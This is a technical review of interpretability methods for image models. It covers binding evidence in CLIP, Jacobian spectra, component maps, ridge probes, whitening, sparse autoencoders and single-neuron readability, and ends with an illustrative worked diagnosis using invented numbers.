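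Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, show that a network's features can contain information that has little effect on its output. CLIP chose the correct caption over one with the objects' colours swapped only 56% of the time. But linear classifiers trained on its image vectors correctly named the colour of a particular object in two-object scenes 96% of the time, compared with 12% for guessing. Classifiers using vectors from a control network, trained to recognise colours without linking them to objects, reached 66%, so not all of the 96% depends on linking colours to objects.

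Patch tokens contain related information. According to *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025), probes can reliably detect whether two patches belong to the same object, especially in DINOv2. Singal (2026) finds in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* that this signal weakens as the patches get farther apart, in both DINO and CLIP models. This is indirect evidence, because knowing which patches belong together is different from knowing which shape is on the left.

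Chung and Kim acknowledge that they did not use trained probes and that a low score doesn't prove the information is absent. The task cannot establish their stronger claim that evenly spread representations do not encode composition.

### Training objective as a confounder

The three ResNet-50s have the highest accuracies and the highest Jacobian effective ranks. Without them, the published values give a correlation of 0.46. Subtracting the average for each type of training objective from both measures, so that only encoders trained in similar ways are compared, gives a correlation of about 0.28 across all 26 encoders, which can't be distinguished from zero with so few models. Among the four supervised encoders, the correlation is negative.

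Chung and Kim argue that the training objective is the underlying cause. They say that methods that penalise correlated features, such as Barlow Twins and VICReg, keep the encoder sensitive in many directions because they act directly on JΣJᵀ, where Σ is the covariance of the pixel changes made by augmentation.

The derivation doesn't work for Barlow Twins. That method correlates two independently altered copies of an image, so to first order the effects of the two alterations average to zero, leaving only the covariance between images. SwAV is also a problem, because it has the highest Jacobian effective rank of all without any such penalty. SwAV, Barlow Twins and VICReg share an architecture that no other encoder in the study uses, so the architecture could be responsible.

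A second experiment largely avoids this confounder. Chung and Kim compared 13 versions of CLIP, all trained with the same objective, on SugarCrepe. In each of the benchmark's 7,511 trials, the model must choose between a correct and a subtly wrong caption for a natural photograph. The correlation between accuracy and Jacobian effective rank was again 0.69, and it was 0.70 after they controlled for ImageNet accuracy and architecture. This is better evidence than the shape task, although the training data differed between versions and the score also depends on the text encoder.

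Neither experiment changes the Jacobian while keeping the rest of the training fixed. To test whether a broader Jacobian spectrum improves binding or is only correlated with it, one could train the same ResNet-50 with and without a penalty on uneven singular values, then test both networks with cosine similarity and linear probes.

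## Reading image models whose spectra have collapsed

Component maps, probes, variance rankings and similarity scores all depend on the feature spectrum, but in different ways. Near-equal eigenvalues can ruin a component map without affecting a probe. A dominant direction can ruin a similarity score even when the component map is still readable.

### Component maps and concept directions

Suppose the first two eigenvalues are equal, and patches on a dog's head score (2, 0) on the first two components while patches on its legs score (0, 2). The map seems to contain a head detector and a leg detector. Axes turned by 45 degrees fit the data equally well, but they give the head patches scores of (1.41, 1.41) and the leg patches scores of (−1.41, 1.41). The first component then contrasts heads with legs, and the second responds to both.

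The distance between the two groups is 2.83 in both maps. Any rotation therefore preserves the distances between patches if the map scales all its colour channels by the same factor, although it changes what a particular colour means. Stretching each channel separately to fill the display range makes the distances depend on the axes too. A three-colour map also needs a clear gap after the third eigenvalue, because otherwise noise determines which subspace the map shows.

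A component map should come with the spectral gap after its last component and the principal angles between subspaces computed from two halves of the images. A second map with rotated axes is an easy way to show readers which patterns to ignore.

Analysts who need individual axes can add a second criterion. Every direction in an exactly tied eigenspace has the same variance, so choosing axes there by another rule doesn't change the variance explained. One option is to pick the directions to which the output is most sensitive. This fails in a fully collapsed classifier, where the classifier weights are proportional to the class means and the sensitivities are tied too. Class means can still be used to choose axes in that case. Varimax favours axes that involve few of the original features, so its axes are only as meaningful as those features. Axes chosen by any rule need their own split-half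 test.

A tie in variance between two components can also be informative, because it may reflect a feature that forms a ring in feature space, such as an edge's orientation or a surface's hue. Points spaced evenly around a circle have equal variance along any two perpendicular axes. A scatter plot of the images' scores on both components shows the ring however the axes are rotated, but a list of the highest-scoring images on one component shows only an arc.

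### Linear probes

A linear probe can use large weights to make up for small variance. If a concept changes one direction by 0.01 while another direction varies by 100, the first direction holds about a hundred-millionth of the variance. A probe without a penalty on its weights can still read the concept perfectly, as long as the first direction contains no noise.

Most probes do penalise large weights. Ridge regression adds ρ times the sum of squared weights to the average squared error. Along a principal component with variance λ, this multiplies the unpenalised weight by

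$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\rho}$$

With a penalty of ρ = 0.01, the probe keeps 99% of the weight where the variance is 1 and 1% where the variance is 0.0001. The penalty therefore helps determine which part of the spectrum a probe can read.

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, measured how much of a layer's variance belongs to the quantities that a probe can read. They drew 10,000 cartoon scenes in each of two styles, each with four people and two animals, and trained ridge probes to predict the 12 position coordinates. The probes reached an average R² (the fraction of variance explained) of 0.88 on the CLS vectors of a DINOv3 model with 768 features. An untrained network of the same design scored 0.33 with the same penalty, which suppressed its low-variance features, and 0.66 with a penalty chosen by cross-validation.

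They then reversed the prediction and used the 12 coordinates to predict the features. The coordinates explained only 18% of the trained network's feature variance and 2% of the untrained network's. Twelve quantities can explain no more variance than the first 12 principal components, which explained 61% in one of the styles. In that style, the coordinates explained 35% of this maximum for the trained network and 5% for the untrained one.

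By a rough calculation, about half of the information the probe uses lies beyond the 32nd component, even though the first 17 components hold 90% of the variance that the positions explain. After rescaling the first 32 components to equal variance, Kutluozen and colleagues found that the positions explained an average of 17% of each one's variance, which adds up to 32 × 0.17 ≈ 5.4 components. If the positions vary independently, the probe's R² of 0.88 corresponds to 12 × 0.88 ≈ 10.6 on the same scale, about twice as much.

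A simulation in the same paper suggests that training settings can change this variance share without changing what a probe can recover. Networks with 1,024 features learned to output two hidden coordinates. Forward R² was 1.000 with or without a penalty on large weights, but reverse R² was 0.99 with the penalty and 0.78 without it.

A collapsed spectrum can inflate the reverse score. On dSprites and MPI3D, two sets of simple rendered objects, trained encoders predicted the objects' properties better than untrained encoders but had lower reverse scores. The untrained encoders had participation ratios of at most 3.8, so a few directions held most of the variance and the reverse score's ceiling was close to 1. Reverse scores should therefore be reported with their ceilings. A network can also have a low reverse score for a property it encodes along a curve or in sparse, low-variance directions,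 as Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge.

Their strongest evidence for learned position directions comes from testing probes on a drawing style they weren't trained on. With averaged patch features from the trained network, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles. For the untrained network, it fell from 0.51 to 0.23.

Huang (2025), in *Spectral Identifiability for Interpretable Probe Geometry*, proposes a criterion for predicting when a probe will be unreliable. The probe reads only the top k eigenvectors of the uncentred feature matrix. It counts as stable if the estimation error of that matrix, measured by operator norm, is smaller than the gap between the kth and (k+1)th eigenvalues. In synthetic tests with 100 to 1,000 samples, classification errors rose sharply when there were fewer than about 500 samples and the estimation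 error approached the gap. Limiting extreme values helped with heavy-tailed data but made little difference with normally distributed data.

The criterion is too lenient by a factor of two. An error can close a gap of up to twice its norm, so the error has to stay below half the gap. Near-ties inside the top k also matter if the probe's weights stay fixed while the eigenvectors rotate, so the weights need refitting whenever the eigenvectors are re-estimated.

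The labels don't enter the matrix either, so its top eigenvectors may not contain the concept. A small gap need not harm an ordinary probe on all the features, because such a probe doesn't select eigenvectors. Huang describes the criterion as sufficient but not necessary, and didn't test it on a trained network.

Kitessa and Zhao (2026), in *Beyond Compression*, use "spectral" in a different sense, to refer to an image's spatial frequencies, which range from low for broad shapes to high for fine detail. They trained ridge probes to predict how an image's energy is divided among 12 frequency bands. The table gives the average correlation on ImageNet images.

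| Model | Patch embedding | Middle layer | Last layer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

The middle layers gave the best predictions in every model. CLIP's final projection, which reduces the number of features, worsened predictions no more than a random projection of the same size. DINOv2's output, its CLS vector, gave worse predictions than its averaged patches. The control for this comparison was a random rotation, which is uninformative because rotating the features doesn't change ridge regression's predictions.

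The penalty complicates the comparison between layers. In the paper's formula as written, ρ is 1 at every layer, so a component with a variance of 0.01 keeps 1% of its weight. Layers with small activations would then look less informative because the probe can hardly use their weaker directions. The peak in the middle may be real, but repeating the test with a penalty tuned separately for each layer would give much stronger evidence for it.

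Tuning the penalty and running the same probe on an untrained network are easy precautions for any probing study. Plotting accuracy against the number of leading components also shows whether the probe depends on the tail of the spectrum. None of these checks shows whether the network uses the concept. Testing that requires changing the features and observing the output.

### Variance and importance

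The variance a feature accounts for is a poor guide to how much a network relies on it. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to compute several properties of their inputs and tried to give each property the same role in the task. Properties that were simple or learned early took up more of the variance than complex or later ones, even when the networks computed all of them equally well. An analyst who kept only the leading components could miss a complex property that the output depends on as much as the simple ones.

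For a linear classifier, combining variance with output sensitivity gives a better ranking. If u is an eigenvector of the uncentred feature matrix with eigenvalue λ, and β is the weight vector for one class, the direction contributes

$$\lambda(\beta^\top u)^2$$

to the average squared class score.

Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023) used this score in *Robust Feature Inference* to defend classifiers against adversarial attacks, which are tiny image changes designed to cause errors. For CIFAR-10, they kept only the ten highest-scoring eigenvectors for each class. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on ordinary images and on attacked images, in which each pixel value changes by up to 8/255. PGD and TRADES are methods of training on attacked images.

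| Training | Ordinary images, before | After | Attacked images, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.3% | 88.5% | 1.0% | 4.4% |
| PGD | 83.5% | 83.2% | 42.2% | 43.3% |
| TRADES | 81.2% | 80.7% | 51.9% | 53.5% |

When Singh and colleagues discarded these directions, the standard network lost nearly seven points of accuracy on ordinary images, so even this score can't be used to identify directions that are safe to ignore. The network also remained almost defenceless against attack, so most of its weakness must lie in the directions they kept.

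When eigenvalues are nearly equal, the scores of individual eigenvectors are arbitrary. Suppose two eigenvectors both have eigenvalue 1 and β has a component of 0.71 along each, so each scores 0.5. If we rotate the eigenvectors by 45 degrees within their plane, one scores 1 and the other 0, so a rule that keeps the top scores could make a different selection. The two scores sum to 1 in both cases, so the total score of a cluster is safe to report.

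Large variance can increase classification error. In a simple model where two classes lie on either side of a boundary, each with its mean at a distance of 1 from it, raising a class's standard deviation across the boundary from 0.5 to 1 raises its error rate from 2.3% to 15.9%. Variation parallel to the boundary has no effect.

Kaushik, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Balanced Data, Imbalanced Spectra*, found a similar relationship in 11 ImageNet encoders. They computed a separate covariance matrix for each of the 1,000 classes. Classes with larger eigenvalues tended to have lower accuracy, with an average correlation of −0.69 at the most predictive eigenvalue in each encoder. Picking the best eigenvalue afterwards inflates this figure, but the overall height of a fitted power law had almost as strong a correlation, at −0.68. In most encoders, the first few eigenvalues and the rate of decay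 were only weakly correlated with accuracy.

These spectra came from about 50 validation images per class, so at most about 49 eigenvalues per class can be nonzero, and their individual values are unreliable. Even so, large differences between classes may not show in a pooled spectrum. Kaushik and colleagues avoided training images that the networks had fitted perfectly because neural collapse would have removed most of the variation within classes.

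Principal components can still be more useful than the alternatives. Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, fitted linear maps that describe how a language model's features change from layer to layer. The eigenvectors of these maps predicted the effects of removing information from the model better than random directions did, but worse than principal components. Dhor and Chen also prove that guaranteeing accurate eigenvectors of such a map requires a spectral gap, while guaranteeing accurate eigenvalues does not, so researchers may not be able to interpret the eigenvalues even when they can estimate them reliably.

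### Similarity scores and local geometry

Linear CKA compares two sets of features on a fixed collection of images, so it can miss differences in how the features change around those images. Suppose an input x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and one network outputs x while another outputs x + 0.01 sin(1000x). Their CKA is above 0.999, but the first output has a slope of 1 everywhere, while the slope of the second ranges from −9 to 11. A tiny change in the input can therefore move the second output about ten times as far as the first, or in the opposite direction.

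Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Gauge-Invariant Representation Holonomy*, propose a measure of local geometry meant to detect such differences. They choose 12 slightly altered versions of an image that form a closed loop. At each step, they look for the rotation that best aligns the features near one point with those near the next. Multiplying the rotations gives a net rotation, and holonomy is its distance from no rotation, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the first hidden layer of a small MNIST network, aligned activations had a CKA of 0.987, but the holonomy was above zero.

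The measured values are too small to be convincing. Most lie between 0.0000003 and 0.000003. In one check, a loop of zero size gave about 0.00000031, while real loops gave less, about 0.00000024. The method as described also aligns each set of vectors with itself, using the same centre. The best rotation is then no rotation, so the result should be zero for every network. Values near 0.0000001 are typical of rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic. However, one demonstration showed a thousandfold difference between two convolutional networks, which rounding error can't easily explain, so the code may differ from the description.

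The reported link with robustness is also weak. The correlation between holonomy and accuracy under attack was about 0.94 across four training methods, but it fell to between 0.22 and 0.28 in individual runs after Sevetlidis and Pavlidis controlled for accuracy on ordinary images.

A more direct test is to make the same small changes to the same images, record how far each network's features move, and compute CKA on those movements. If one dominant direction determines the ordinary CKA score, the analyst should also report the score without that direction and without the images that created it.

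### What whitening repairs and what it amplifies

Whitening subtracts the mean, rotates the data onto its principal components and divides each component by its standard deviation. Every direction with nonzero variance then has variance 1, which removes arbitrary differences in scale. If one layer's features are an invertible linear transformation of another's, the two whitened sets differ only by a rotation.

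Whitening does not determine the axes. All its eigenvalues are equal, so PCA on whitened features returns arbitrary directions. (Dividing each original feature by its own standard deviation is a milder step that leaves the correlations in place.)

It also amplifies noise. Suppose a layer has one strong signal, one weak signal and 100 directions that contain only noise, and that the noise variance is 0.01 in every direction:

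| Direction | Signal variance | Noise variance | Noise variance after whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong signal | 100 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Weak signal | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Each of the other 100 | 0 | 0.01 | 1 |

Noise makes up 1% of the total variance before whitening and 98.5% afterwards. Keeping only the first two components before whitening reduces the noise share to 25%, but requires enough images to distinguish the weak signal (total variance 0.02) from the noise. Dividing by √(λ + ε) instead of √λ also limits how much the noise is amplified. With ε = 1, noise makes up about half of the total variance.

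Whitened similarity scores also have a high baseline when there are few images. With 384 features and 1,000 images, two sets of noise have an expected linear CKA of about 384/999, or 0.38, after whitening. With 768 features, it is about 0.77. The analyst should therefore fit the whitening on one set of images, compare the networks on another, and also report the score after shuffling one network's feature vectors across the images, as a baseline.

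### Sparse autoencoders

The directions that a sparse autoencoder learns are called its dictionary. The usual training loss combines the reconstruction error with a penalty on the sizes of the coefficients.

The penalty can determine axes where PCA can't. The four points (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) have equal variance in every direction. A dictionary aligned with the two axes needs one coefficient of size 1 for each point. If the dictionary is rotated by 45 degrees, each point needs two coefficients of 0.71, a total of 1.41, so the penalty is lower for the original axes. If the points are instead spread evenly around a circle, the average penalty is the same for every rotation, and different training runs can return different axes.

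*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) shows that rings also cause dictionaries to split one feature into many. If only one direction may be active at a time, reconstructing every point on a circle to within 10% of its radius takes 16 directions, even with coefficients of either sign. Reconstructing to within 1% takes 158. Two directions are enough if both may be active, but adding more still lowers the sparsity penalty, because a point on the diagonal has a penalty of 1 with its own direction instead of 1.41 with the original two.

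Dalili and Mahdavi's remedy is to make groups of directions active together, so that one group can represent a whole subspace. In the language model Mistral-7B, a single group kept the months of the year arranged in a ring, while an ordinary autoencoder spread them over many directions. The remedy suits a stable eigenspace with nearly equal eigenvalues, but they tested it only on synthetic data and language models.

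If a spectrum is so concentrated that one direction holds 91% of the variance, an autoencoder that reconstructs only that direction still explains 91%. Weak features may disappear altogether, because a feature of size a on its own dictionary direction receives a coefficient of a − λ when a is larger than the penalty λ, and zero otherwise. With λ = 0.1, a feature of size 0.05 receives a coefficient of zero, however much the output depends on it. Researchers should therefore break down the reconstruction error by group of eigenvalues and recompute the outputs from the reconstructed features.

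Variation between runs needs checking too. Dhor and Chen cite studies in which autoencoders with different random seeds or dictionary sizes found materially different features in the same activations. Directions that recur across seeds are better candidates for interpretation. If only a subspace recurs, we can interpret the subspace but not the individual directions within it.

### Single neurons

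One advantage of neurons over principal components is that the network applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same vector has coordinates (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating the axes back gives (1, −1). Rotating the neuron axes therefore changes what the network computes, even if the neurons' variances are equal.

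This argument applies to channels after a ReLU and to the hidden units of a transformer's MLP. It is weaker for the tokens that a vision transformer passes from block to block, because no nonlinearity acts on their features one at a time.

Researchers largely moved away from interpreting single neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) offers some support for looking beyond single neurons. It applies sparse autoencoders to five early layers of InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), with two to eight times as many dictionary directions as neurons. At least some neurons that had seemed uninterpretable helped represent interpretable features.

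In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field had misread the evidence from image models. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in a version with the same size and training data and an architecture changed to help deep layers learn. Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them all broadly readable. Neurons in smaller versions covered more general concepts, such as cars, instead of mixing unrelated ones.

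Cammarata also re-examined a well-known circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. The original interpretation was that later neurons could recover the car feature from this set, but Cammarata found none that did.

If this account is right, a near-tied spectrum is much less of an obstacle, because the analyst can skip the eigenvectors and read the neurons. The essay presents it as a working hypothesis. Several findings would count against it:

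- Descriptions written from a neuron's strongest activations fail to predict its responses to new images, including the weaker ones.
- Random directions in the same layer are as easy to describe as the neurons.
- Later layers depend on a concept that only a combination of unrelated neurons carries.
- Switching off a neuron mainly affects images that its description doesn't cover.

The autoencoder results for InceptionV1 come close to the third of these, but a combination of related neurons would also fit Cammarata's account. A readable new version of InceptionV1 with a changed architecture shows that such a network is possible, but does not show that the neurons of a standard ResNet-50 or DINOv2 are readable.

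The follow-up work so far has studied language models. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that neurons in these models are sparse, predictable and easy to describe concisely. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled.

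*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model needs for each token if its loss may rise by only 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. An explanation can therefore be too long for anyone to follow even if each neuron in it is readable.

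### A worked diagnosis (illustrative)

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a ResNet-18 has learned to classify ten kinds of object. An analyst studies a late block, but not the final one, using one pooled vector of 512 features for each of 10,000 training images (1,000 per class, without random cropping). After centring, the first component accounts for 40% of the variance, and the next nine account for between 5.9% and 6.1% each. The components after the tenth together account for 6%, of which the eleventh contributes 0.05 percentage points.

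1. **Summary numbers.** The participation ratio is 5.2, which could suggest that the layer uses about five directions.
2. **Gaps.** The relative gap is 85% after the first eigenvalue, under 1% between neighbours from the second to the tenth, and 99% after the tenth. With 10,000 independent images, North's threshold is 1.4%, so the second to tenth eigenvalues form one cluster.
3. **Split halves.** The first eigenvector is nearly identical in both halves. The next nine mix with one another, but the subspace they span moves by only 3 degrees.
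4. **Extreme images.** One hundred images have very large scores on the first component, and all have white backgrounds. Without them, the component disappears, nine directions hold 10% of the variance each, and the participation ratio is 11.1. Removing 100 random images changes almost nothing.
5. **Class means.** Among the remaining images, the class means are equally long and about 96 degrees apart, and most of the variance in the nine directions lies between classes. Partial neural collapse therefore explains the near-tie.
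6. **Effect on the output.** Removing the first component from every feature vector changes 0.4% of the predictions. Removing the nine-dimensional subspace reduces accuracy to about 10%, the level of guessing.
7. **A probe.** A probe detects whether the object touches the edge of the picture in 88% of held-out images, where guessing would give 50%. It reaches 51% with only the first ten components, and 64% on an untrained network.
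8. **A second network.** A network trained from another seed has the same spectrum, but its dominant images have blue backgrounds. CKA between the two is 0.17 with all images and close to 1 without either network's dominant images.

| Tempting reading | What the evidence permits |
|---|---|
| The layer uses about five directions. | One per cent of the images produced that number. For the rest, nine directions hold 90% of the variance. |
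| The first component is the layer's main concept. | It separates images with white backgrounds and has little effect on the predictions. |
| The fourth component detects trucks. | Only the nine-dimensional subspace is stable. The mean of the truck images is a better truck direction. |
| Contact with the edge is one of the layer's main features. | A probe can read it, mostly from directions with little variance. Whether the classifier uses it is unknown. |
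| The two networks learned different features. | They differ in how they treat a few extreme images and agree closely on the rest. |
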